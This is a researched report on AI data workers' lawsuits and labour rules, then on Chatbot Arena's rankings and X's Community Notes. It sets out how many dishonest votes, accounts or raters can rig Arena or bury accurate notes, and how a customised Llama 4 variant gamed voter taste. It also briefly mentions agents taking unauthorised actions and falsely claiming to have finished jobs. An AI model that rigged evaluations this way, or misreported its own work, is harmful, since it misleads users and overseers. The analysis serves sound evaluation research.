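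The two sides settled before trial, so no court applied the test to Scale. Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million and denied liability. The money is for people who did this work while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The court has given preliminary approval, so class members can be told about the settlement and object to it before a judge decides whether to make it final. If 10,000 people shared the fund and lawyers took a third, each person would get about $830. The settlement doesn't establish that anyone was an employee, and it doesn't bind other vendors.

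Workers filed two more suits within weeks of McKinney's. In one, Outlier workers alleged that Scale had them write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards. Chloe Agape, who is based in New York, brought another case on 9 May 2025. According to Gazetteer SF, Agape started as a contractor in November 2023, became an hourly employee by March 2024 and moved to a salary that June, and alleges that the work was similar throughout. Each change of status would have altered her legal rights.

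On the day Agape sued, the US Labor Department dropped an investigation into Scale that had begun under President Biden. That left private lawsuits as the main way to find out whether the company had obeyed the law.

Surge AI faces a similar claim. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reported the allegation that the company deliberately misclassified annotators on projects for clients such as Meta and OpenAI, gaining a "major windfall in labor costs". There seems to be no public ruling yet on whether those annotators were employees.

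The misclassification suit against Mercor may never be decided in open court. A worker named White filed it as a proposed class action in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026. Morse (2026) reported in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* that by June Mercor was asking the judge to send the dispute to arbitration. Arbitration is a private hearing, and many contracts require workers to bring their claims to it one at a time. The Supreme Court upheld such terms for employees in 2018. Few lawyers will take a single claim worth $1,500, though 10,000 such claims together would be worth $15 million. Workers sometimes respond by filing thousands of individual cases at once, which is expensive for a company that has agreed to pay the arbitrators' fees.

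### The Kenyan cases

The main Kenyan cases concern people who moderated Facebook posts rather than trained chatbots. They matter for AI work because Sama employed the moderators, and the courts have to decide whether its client, Meta, is also responsible for how Sama treated them.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. In March 2023 another 183 moderators sued after Sama withdrew from content moderation and laid them off. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the allegations in the two cases include human trafficking, unfair dismissal, poor working conditions and union busting. The larger group also alleges that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire people who had worked for Sama.

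So far the moderators have mainly won the right to sue Meta in Kenya. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company that wasn't registered there. The labour court rejected this in February 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases in September 2024. AP reported then that the larger group was seeking $1.6 billion. In an early ruling in that group's case, a judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's own software. Raters who use an AI developer's own software could try the same argument.

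The moderators have also had setbacks. They said that nobody had obeyed a court order to pay them while their case was pending, but a judge found that Meta and its contractors were not in contempt, according to DW's *Kenya*. The two sides tried mediation in 2023 without reaching a settlement. The court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings, and the moderators' main allegations remain unproven.

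In August 2026 another 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). That is 120 million shillings each, or a little over $900,000. In November The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). By comparison, Facebook settled a lawsuit by American moderators in 2020 for $52 million, in a deal that covered more than 10,000 people and promised each of them at least $1,000.

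### Convention No. 193

The lawsuits are about whether particular workers are employees. A new treaty from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency where governments, employers and unions all vote, partly avoids that question by giving certain rights to everyone who works through a platform. The ILO's annual conference adopted the treaty, Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) is the fullest early analysis. De Stefano, a law professor, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations.

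The Convention defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request, whether online or in a particular place. Outlier easily fits this definition, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work the Convention covers. An outsourcing firm whose managers hand out tasks in an office may not fit. The Convention covers intermediaries only if they supply workers to a platform. It could therefore exclude employees like those Sama hired in Nairobi, even though they provided some of the strongest evidence of harm.

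Several duties apply whatever a worker's status. Governments must protect platform workers' right to organise and bargain, protect them from harassment, including online, and let them see, correct and erase their personal data. They must also prohibit platforms from suspending accounts on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. Before people start work, platforms must tell them about any automated systems that monitor or evaluate them.

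The Convention guarantees a minimum wage only to employees, and governments need only "give consideration" to extending it to other workers. It also lets them give self-employed platform workers the same weak social security that other self-employed people get.

Some of the other duties are vague. Workers can ask for a written explanation of important automated decisions, and for a review if a platform withholds their pay or suspends them. The platform must have "appropriate human involvement", which De Stefano reads as requiring a person who can reverse the decision. That reading is sensible but goes beyond the text. The employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated this article behind closed doors, so there is little record of what they meant.

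The Convention also lets workers leave a situation they reasonably believe poses "imminent and serious danger" to life or health. De Stefano applies this right to harmful online content. A vendor could reply that no single passage is an imminent danger, since the harm usually builds over months. The general duty to prevent work-related illness probably gives these workers a stronger argument.

*ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy* (Garcia, 2026) points out that the Convention does not bind a country until that country ratifies it and puts it into national law. ILO conventions normally come into force a year after two countries have ratified them, and those countries must then report regularly on how they apply them. Every ILO member must put a new convention before its lawmakers, normally within a year, but the lawmakers can reject it. The United States, where most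 of the large vendors are based, has ratified very few ILO conventions. That matters less if Kenya ratifies this one, because it says that the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" apply. That wording is open to dispute, so a Kenyan freelancer may still have to challenge a contract that names a Californian court.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union can do more to make governments act, because its members must turn directives into national law by a deadline. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to work done in the EU wherever the platform is based.

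The best-known rule in the EU Platform Work Directive concerns misclassification. If the facts show that a platform controls and directs a person's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform must prove otherwise (Alvarado Caycho, 2026, *EU Platform Work Directive*). For example, a French Outlier worker might show that Scale sets the rates, limits the time for each task and monitors the worker's screen. If French law counts those facts as control, Scale would have to prove that the worker is independent.

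National law decides which facts count towards employee status. Parekh and Bell report in *EU Platform Work Directive*, an article from the employment law firm Littler, that the EU first tried to agree on common criteria but failed. The same Outlier worker could therefore be an employee in one country and a freelancer in another. An Irish partner at Littler expects platforms to rebut the presumption of employment in many cases.

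The directive's rules on algorithmic management may help data workers more, because most of these rules also protect the self-employed. Platforms must disclose their automated systems, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can ask for an explanation and a human review of important decisions, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. These rules would have helped the Outlier worker who waited three months to get an account back.

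Some evidence from other kinds of platform work suggests that human review is worth having. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), who both work for Human Rights Watch, report these figures in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

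The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. It restricts facial recognition only when a platform searches a database to identify someone. The directive still allows platforms to check a worker's face against that worker's own stored photograph, so Outlier's repeated identity checks could continue if they satisfy privacy law.

Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact one another. This could be useful to data workers, who often work alone and under confidentiality agreements.

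| Protection | Who gets it under Convention No. 193 | Who gets it under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Employees | Employees, under national law |
| Information about automated systems | Everyone | Everyone |
| Human role in suspensions | Everyone, on request, but governments may take status into account | Everyone, before the decision |
| Health and safety | Everyone, but duties may vary with status | Employees |

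Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put the directive into law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report that draws on EUobserver. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. Just before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, still hadn't published a draft. Four countries have a privacy complaint against Outlier, and Italy is the only one of them that met the deadline.

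A worker in one of the other countries can't rely on the directive alone to sue a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't create a presumption that their country's law excludes. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

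The GDPR already gives workers some protection by restricting important decisions that a machine makes alone. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

The directive covers people hired through intermediaries, at least on paper. Governments must give them the same protection as people who contract with the platform directly. *A window of opportunity at risk* (Witzak, 2026) calls evasion through subcontracting perhaps the most serious threat to regulation.

 

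In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery and support requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly. Germany's upper house has made a similar proposal. In AI work, the directive could make Scale responsible for people it hires through a staffing firm. It is much less likely to apply to the AI developer that ordered the data, because the developer is only the platform's customer.

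### What organising has won

Google's raters have made the clearest gain. After a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union, pay for raters at RaterLabs, a subsidiary of the vendor Appen, rose at the start of 2023 from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. The raters had no formal union contract, so the vendor made no binding promise about future pay.

Workers have found it harder to turn formal union recognition into results. In 2023, a group of contractors who worked on YouTube Music through the outsourcing firm Cognizant voted unanimously to join the union. The National Labor Relations Board decided that Google was their joint employer and ordered it to bargain. Google appealed, the contract with Cognizant ended, and in January 2025 a federal court dismissed the case as moot.

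Joint-employer rules can also discourage a client from protecting contract workers, because setting a wage floor could be treated as evidence that the client controls them. In 2024 Google stopped requiring its American suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour, a change that Reuters reported could help it avoid having to bargain with their staff.

Confidentiality agreements make organising harder still. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want companies to let data workers act collectively and bargain without fear of breaching these agreements. Some of the workers GlobalLogic dismissed in 2025 had been campaigning over pay and job security, and two complained to the labour board that they had been unfairly dismissed. GlobalLogic cut enough jobs that the timing alone doesn't prove retaliation.

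More than 150 moderators and data workers voted in Nairobi in May 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union. Kenyan data workers launched the Data Labelers Association in early 2025. Both have made the work much more visible, but neither seems to have negotiated a pay agreement with a major vendor.

### Flexible work, and work that moves

Vendors have a reasonable case for using contractors. A developer may need 5,000 people for three weeks and then none, and many contractors have another job or care for someone at home. If vendors had to employ everyone, they would probably hire fewer people and give them fixed shifts. That would suit someone who needs a steady income, but it might exclude a doctor who wants to write rubrics for two hours on a Sunday.

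Some evidence supports this concern. After California extended the ABC test to most industries in 2020, self-employment in the affected occupations fell by about 10% and ordinary employment didn't rise to make up for it, according to a 2024 study from the free-market Mercatus Center. But the pandemic began the same year, which makes the effect hard to isolate. Employment law also allows flexible hours, and many employees in the American survey had them.

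Work can also move abroad. Remotasks left Kenya in 2024, though there is no public proof that litigation was the reason. Meta's moderation work moved from Nairobi to Accra. The Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2025 that moderators there described similar psychological harm. Kenya's government is aware of the risk of losing work, and Gathimba (*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, 2026) argues that the government's desire for outsourcing jobs has led it to side with Meta in a separate case.

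The risk that stronger rights will drive work away varies with the task. A vendor can move simple image labelling to another country within weeks, or give more of it to an AI model. It can't easily replace a Californian tax lawyer or a native speaker of Swahili. Stronger rights are therefore safest for workers with local knowledge, who often have more bargaining power already. For other workers, the risk depends largely on whether competing countries adopt similar rules. If Kenya ratifies Convention No. 193 and Ghana doesn't, vendors will have one more reason to choose Ghana.

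## Can open public voting rank AI systems fairly?

Chatbot Arena is a free website where anyone can compare AI models. Its raters are unpaid, so they have no wage to cheat for and no vendor watching their screens. This makes the site a good test of whether unpaid public judgement avoids the problems of paid rating. But developers advertise their places in its ranking, so they and anyone who wants a particular company to win have a reason to influence the result.

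Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

### From votes to a ranking

The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), describes a system in which a visitor types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Because visitors bring their own questions, a developer can't simply train a model on a fixed list of answers.

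Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn votes into scores, scaled so that a model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of their battles. A 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4%. A tie counts as half a win for each model. Not every pair of models has to meet, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula ranks A above C.

The site had 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026 and had collected 82 million votes, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million, after a first round of $100 million in May 2025. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) put the company's value at $1.7 billion. In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

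Arena sells evaluations based on the kind of judgements its voters make for free. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its paid service for AI labs and other businesses, launched in September 2025, was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. Customers pay by volume, so Arena earns more when they run more tests. Many of them also have systems in the ranking. There is no public evidence that payment has bought anyone a better place, and Arena's business would suffer badly if it had. But Arena has a financial interest in the matter when it argues that extensive testing is harmless.

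### Testing many versions in private

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, different from the one released to the public, took second place in Arena's ranking. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, in which many of its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. Arena then tested the public version, which came 32nd.

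Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They combined several sources covering two million battles and 243 models. They found that 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google had competed under made-up names between January and March 2025. Arena let developers test such variants, see the scores privately and choose which model to release. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena.

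Publishing only the best of several scores inflates a ranking even if the models tested are identical. Suppose a company's model has a true score of 1200, and each test uses 1,200 votes. Luck will typically move the measured score about 10 points up or down. If the company tests ten copies and publishes the highest score, that score will average about 1215. Suppose a rival tests a slightly better model, with a true score of 1210, only once. The weaker model will rank higher about 68% of the time, compared with 24% if each company ran one test.

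Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real site. They entered the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

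The size of the advantage is more doubtful. The researchers' simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated models varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated that a developer that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points. A rough calculation for identical models gives about 14, so Arena's figure is plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck. Arena also pointed out that this part fades as new votes come in.

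Real variants differ, though, and a developer that picks the one voters like best keeps that advantage even as more votes come in. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but that depends on how well voters' taste tracks quality. Llama 4's fall from second place to 32nd was far too large to be luck, and it shows how much a developer can gain by tailoring a model to these voters.

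### Unequal data

Arena's battles also give developers real users' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

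Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles. Singh and colleagues' figures give a similar total of 38.6% when fully open-source models, which they counted separately at 8.9%, are added to open-weight models. Arena explains the imbalance by saying that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them, and that large companies tend to have several of the best. This is reasonable for a website that wants people to come back, but it also gives the leading companies more data to help them stay ahead.

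To test how useful the data is, the researchers trained a model on text with varying shares of Arena data. When they increased the share from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but gains on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena's kind of question, but not how many places it would gain in the public ranking.

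Showing some models more often than others could also make the scores less accurate. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that, in a separate comparison of rating systems, the Bradley–Terry method was accurate only when models had been compared equally often. A new model with few comparisons could look stronger than it was. Arena now reweights votes to correct for how often it shows each model. This can remove a bias, but a model with few votes will still have a less certain score.

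### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues called the private testing policy "unstated". Arena replied that it had published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test models privately. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers found no private models from academic labs, but these labs may not have known about the option or may have had little to test.

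Arena has tightened its rules. At first it planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. As of 30 April 2026, its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, instead applies the label to any model that competed anonymously before its release, until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

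Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the rules, keeps these changes but fully adopts only one of the researchers' five main recommendations.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer sees private scores, and it can withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit |
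| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Mostly equal chances, with adjustments, including for visitors' experience |
| List all retired models publicly | Adopted |

The provisional label deals with luck fairly well, as long as readers notice it. But most publicity comes in the days after a release, when the lucky score may still be displayed. If Arena published every private score, outsiders could see how many attempts a developer had made to get a high rank. Developers would dislike that because it would expose failed experiments, though Arena could probably address much of their objection by publishing only the number of variants tested.

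### How many votes does it take to rig a ranking?

Outsiders can also try to change the ranking by voting dishonestly. They might be employees or fans of an AI company, or people who have bet on which company has the best model, since betting sites have used Arena's leaderboard to settle such bets. Hiding the models' names is meant to stop voters from favouring one, but two studies found that this protection is weak.

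*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Google and several universities, reports that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. The team also simulated attacks on a copy of the voting records. It took 696 dishonest votes to move the second-placed model to first place, and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there.

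The attack took more work than those numbers suggest. The chosen model appeared in few battles, so the attacker had to go through about 45,000 to cast the 696 votes. At half a minute each, that would take one person 375 hours. A serious attacker would use software, which Arena could try to detect.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient strategy. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, they raised models' ranks with hundreds of new votes. In one demonstration, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places over about 27,000 new votes, compared with one place under ordinary voting. The difference in efficiency between the two studies is larger than it first appears, because Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker takes part in as a vote. Counted that way, the attack in the other study needs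 tens of thousands of votes rather than a thousand.

Both teams warned Arena in 2024, several months before publishing. The Google-led team worked with its developers on defences. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote, and a system for detecting suspicious users. It began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test that tries to distinguish people from software. The team concluded that these measures make an attack substantially more expensive. Min and colleagues also evaluated several defences but called for stronger ones.

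A login helps mainly by making each vote traceable to an account. If Arena allowed 50 votes a day per account, 30 accounts could complete 45,000 battles in a month. Sellers ask about $70 for an account on a paid platform, so somebody with a commercial motive could afford that many. The more efficient strategy would need far fewer accounts. Stricter identity checks would raise the price again but also drive away some of the casual visitors whose opinions Arena wants.

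Arena told the Google-led team that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is mildly reassuring, though a successful attacker would try to look like an ordinary voter. Once votes have been cast, the scoring formula offers little protection because it gives an organised group's votes the same weight as anyone else's. Some other systems require agreement across opposing groups.

### When two votes decide first place

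A ranking can also be fragile when everyone votes honestly. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. In an older public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

In each of the two votes, a version of GPT-4 that ranked second had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Unexpected results like these move scores the most. For a model with 5,000 battles, removing one loss in a battle it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by roughly a sixth of a point, so removing two raises it by about a third. This can change the order of the top two models only if they are less than about a third of a point apart.

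The two models, both versions of GPT-4 Turbo released a few months apart, were effectively tied. With a gap that small, the higher-ranked model would be expected to win about 50.05% of battles between them. With 5,000 battles each, luck alone would typically move either score by five or six points.

The test also looks for the most damaging votes to remove. Taking away two votes at random would almost never change anything. Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other rankings, including one for basketball teams:

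| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Basketball is nearly as fragile by this measure, and few people would call its results arbitrary. AI judges weren't clearly steadier than human ones. MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, was much less fragile, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be due to expert judges and better questions. But it compared only six models, which probably had wider gaps between them.

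Careless voting is a more realistic worry than the loss of two particular votes. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao, Rush and Goyal, who replaced 10% of the votes with random ones and found that two of the models they studied moved by up to five places. If one visitor in ten clicks without reading, a difference of a few places may be weak evidence that one model is better than another.

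More votes make each score more precise, but they can't separate models that are equally good. It is better to show the uncertainty, as Arena has done since November 2025 by publishing a "rank spread" beside each model's position. The spread gives the best and worst ranks that fit the margins of error. If three models score 1500, 1495 and 1480, each give or take 6 points, the first two both get a spread of 1 to 2, and the third is clearly third. Huang and colleagues found that removing a few votes could also change some earlier rankings based on margins of error, so the spread isn't a complete answer. Although a single winner makes a better headline, the spread is still far more informative.

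### Do voters reward style over accuracy?

Even a precise ranking measures only which answers people prefer. As The Next Web (2026) pointed out, that isn't the same as which answers are correct. Voters, like paid raters, can easily miss a confidently worded error.

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction for style. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and list items. A model's answers vary in length from one battle to the next, so the calculation can estimate how much voters favour longer answers and subtract that advantage.

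Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's answers are twice as long and it wins 57% of their battles. Without the correction, A would lead by about 49 points. If answers twice as long usually win 57% of the time against equally good ones, the correction gives the models equal scores, because length accounts for A's whole lead.

Correcting for length and formatting changed the ranking noticeably. The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. This is good evidence that length and formatting had been influencing votes. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking measures accuracy. Showing that would require checking whether models that rise also make fewer factual errors.

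The correction will probably succeed only partly, for two reasons. A longer answer sometimes wins because it contains something useful that the shorter one left out, so the correction may remove credit that the model deserved. It also can't adjust for features it doesn't count, so a short, plain answer that is confident but wrong could still win votes. LMArena has also worked on controlling for sentiment, which may account for some of the cheerfulness, but flattery is harder to count than bullet points. Correcting for headings and bold type would not offset the preference for flattery that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found among Chatbot Arena's voters.

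Corrections work better when the biasing feature can't be a sign of quality. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company began counting votes from a new kind of battle, which starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to, so it added a term to correct for each bias. Being on the left doesn't make an answer better, so removing that advantage is safe, but removing the advantage of length isn't, because length can be a sign of quality.

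Surge AI, one of Arena's harshest critics, argues that voters skim the answers and reward length and formatting over facts. Surge sells expert judgements and, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, uses public benchmarks to help sell its services, so it benefits if developers lose faith in free votes. This interest makes the claim worth checking, but the size of the style correction from Arena's own founders supports part of it.

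Arena now relies less on votes for some purposes. In June 2026 it introduced a ranking of AI agents that also counts what happens during a task, such as whether the user downloads the finished file or has to ask again. For at least one measure in this ranking, whether a model uses the command line reliably, visitors supply the tasks and an AI model does the judging. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures failures that are hard for a casual voter to notice, such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a job.

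## Does requiring agreement between opposing groups prevent manipulation?

An organised group can push a model up Arena's ranking by casting enough votes. A bridging algorithm makes this harder by rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree. The largest working test of such an algorithm is Community Notes, in which volunteers on the social network X, formerly Twitter, write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. Community Notes covers posts rather than AI models, but its unpaid raters have dealt with contested topics since 2021. X publishes both the ratings and the code, so outsiders can study it far more closely than they can study any vendor's workforce.

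By December 2025, about 1.3 million people had given 184 million ratings to 2.2 million notes on X, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026). To join Community Notes, people need an X account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent rule violations. They start by rating notes and can earn the right to write them. Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025 and adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok and YouTube have tried similar systems.

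### How the score works

Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. The algorithm then looks for the numbers that best predict all the ratings through one formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The first term, μ, is a baseline for all raters and notes, and i_u is the generosity of rater u. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are f_u and f_n, which can be positive or negative. Their product is positive when both lean the same way, so it accounts for the support that a shared viewpoint can explain. The note's remaining support is i_n. X normally shows a note to everyone only if i_n reaches 0.40.

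The Community Notes algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, with no labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared these inferred viewpoints with the politicians that X users follow. In all 13 countries they studied, the inferred viewpoints reflected the main political divide.

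Suppose μ is 0.2, which is close to the real value, all raters are equally generous, and two opposing camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Note A mocks a politician. One camp loves it and gives it an average of 1.0, while the other gives it 0.1. Note B links to a public record, and both camps give it 0.7. For note A,

0.2 + i + f = 1.0 and 0.2 + i − f = 0.1

so i is 0.35 and f is 0.45. For note B, i is 0.50 and f is zero. X would therefore show B but not A. This would still be true if A's admirers outnumbered its critics nine to one, although A would then have a plain average of 0.91 against B's 0.70. Extra votes from the same camp don't help, because the viewpoint term already explains them.

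The same arithmetic lets either camp block any note, including a true one, by rating it below 0.2. Even if the other camp gives the note a perfect 1.0, i will then fall short of 0.40.

The real algorithm also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the algorithm treats each note as if about nine extra people had found it no better than the baseline. Note B would need about 36 ratings to overcome this.

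### Accuracy and reach

The notes that X shows seem to be mostly accurate, at least on subjects where experts can check them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, summarise the outside research in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One study found that 97% of the notes it examined on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Another found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. A third found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and doubled the odds that the people who wrote those posts would delete them.

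There is less evidence about Meta's version because Meta doesn't publish its data. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed notes from the November 2026 American midterms and concluded that amateur fact-checkers behave differently from professionals.

A note can only affect what happens after it appears. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a note appears that late and halves the remaining engagement, it prevents only a tenth of the total. This helps explain why another study found that the launch of Community Notes had a limited effect on overall engagement with misinformation, even though individual notes work well.

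Half of the notes that X showed in early 2025 appeared within about 15 hours of the post, and the average delay was 26 hours, according to figures in Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. X has been working on alerts for people who liked, replied to or reposted a post that later gets a note, as Mehrotra (2026) reported in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*. These alerts would reach some of the people who saw the post before the note appeared.

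### The notes that nobody sees

X shows only about 9% of proposed notes, and Meta about 6%. Raters explicitly reject very few. About 88% of X's notes are stuck in a category called "Needs More Ratings", according to DiResta (2026) in the newsletter *Briefing*. The name is misleading for some of these notes, which have plenty of ratings but no agreement between the camps. However, Laprevotte examined about 530,000 waiting notes that had passed every other test, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them.

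Notes about elections have particular trouble getting through. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared them with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X showed 39% of notes that reported scams, frauds and impersonations. Some of the election notes it didn't show were presumably wrong or mere opinion, so not every unshown note is a loss. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that an algorithm that requires agreement across a political divide will inevitably do too little about the posts that divide people most.

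*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) describes a clear example. On 3 June 2026, an automated Associated Press feed updated the count in two steps, a minute apart. A screenshot taken between them seemed to show that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 new votes. The second step gave Pratt 21,870, more than either main rival. DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the false claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes debunked the claim and eight defended it. X showed none of the 60, and the accurate ones had mostly failed because raters disagreed, not because they had too few ratings.

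The bridging requirement therefore kept both the true and the false notes hidden. Nobody has shown that a group coordinated its votes to cause this. Ordinary partisan disagreement was enough to keep the notes hidden, even after the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, had called the claim false.

### Suppressing good notes

People who want to bury a note only have to prevent opposing groups from agreeing that it is helpful. Truong and colleagues tested how many raters this would take by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. They used simulated ratings so that they would know which notes were truly helpful. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread across notes and raters much as they are on X. The dishonest raters behaved normally until they met a note good enough to publish, and then swapped "helpful" and "not helpful".

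When dishonest raters did this to every good note, about 12% of raters were enough to make the system publish only unhelpful notes. When they targeted only notes that leaned one way, about 20% could suppress all of those while leaving the other side's notes almost unaffected. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they mostly rated their own side's notes.

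The system fails so abruptly because of a filter meant to remove bad raters. The filter removes people whose ratings match the algorithm's decisions less than two-thirds of the time. Once there are enough dishonest raters to change those decisions, their ratings start to match, and the filter no longer removes them.

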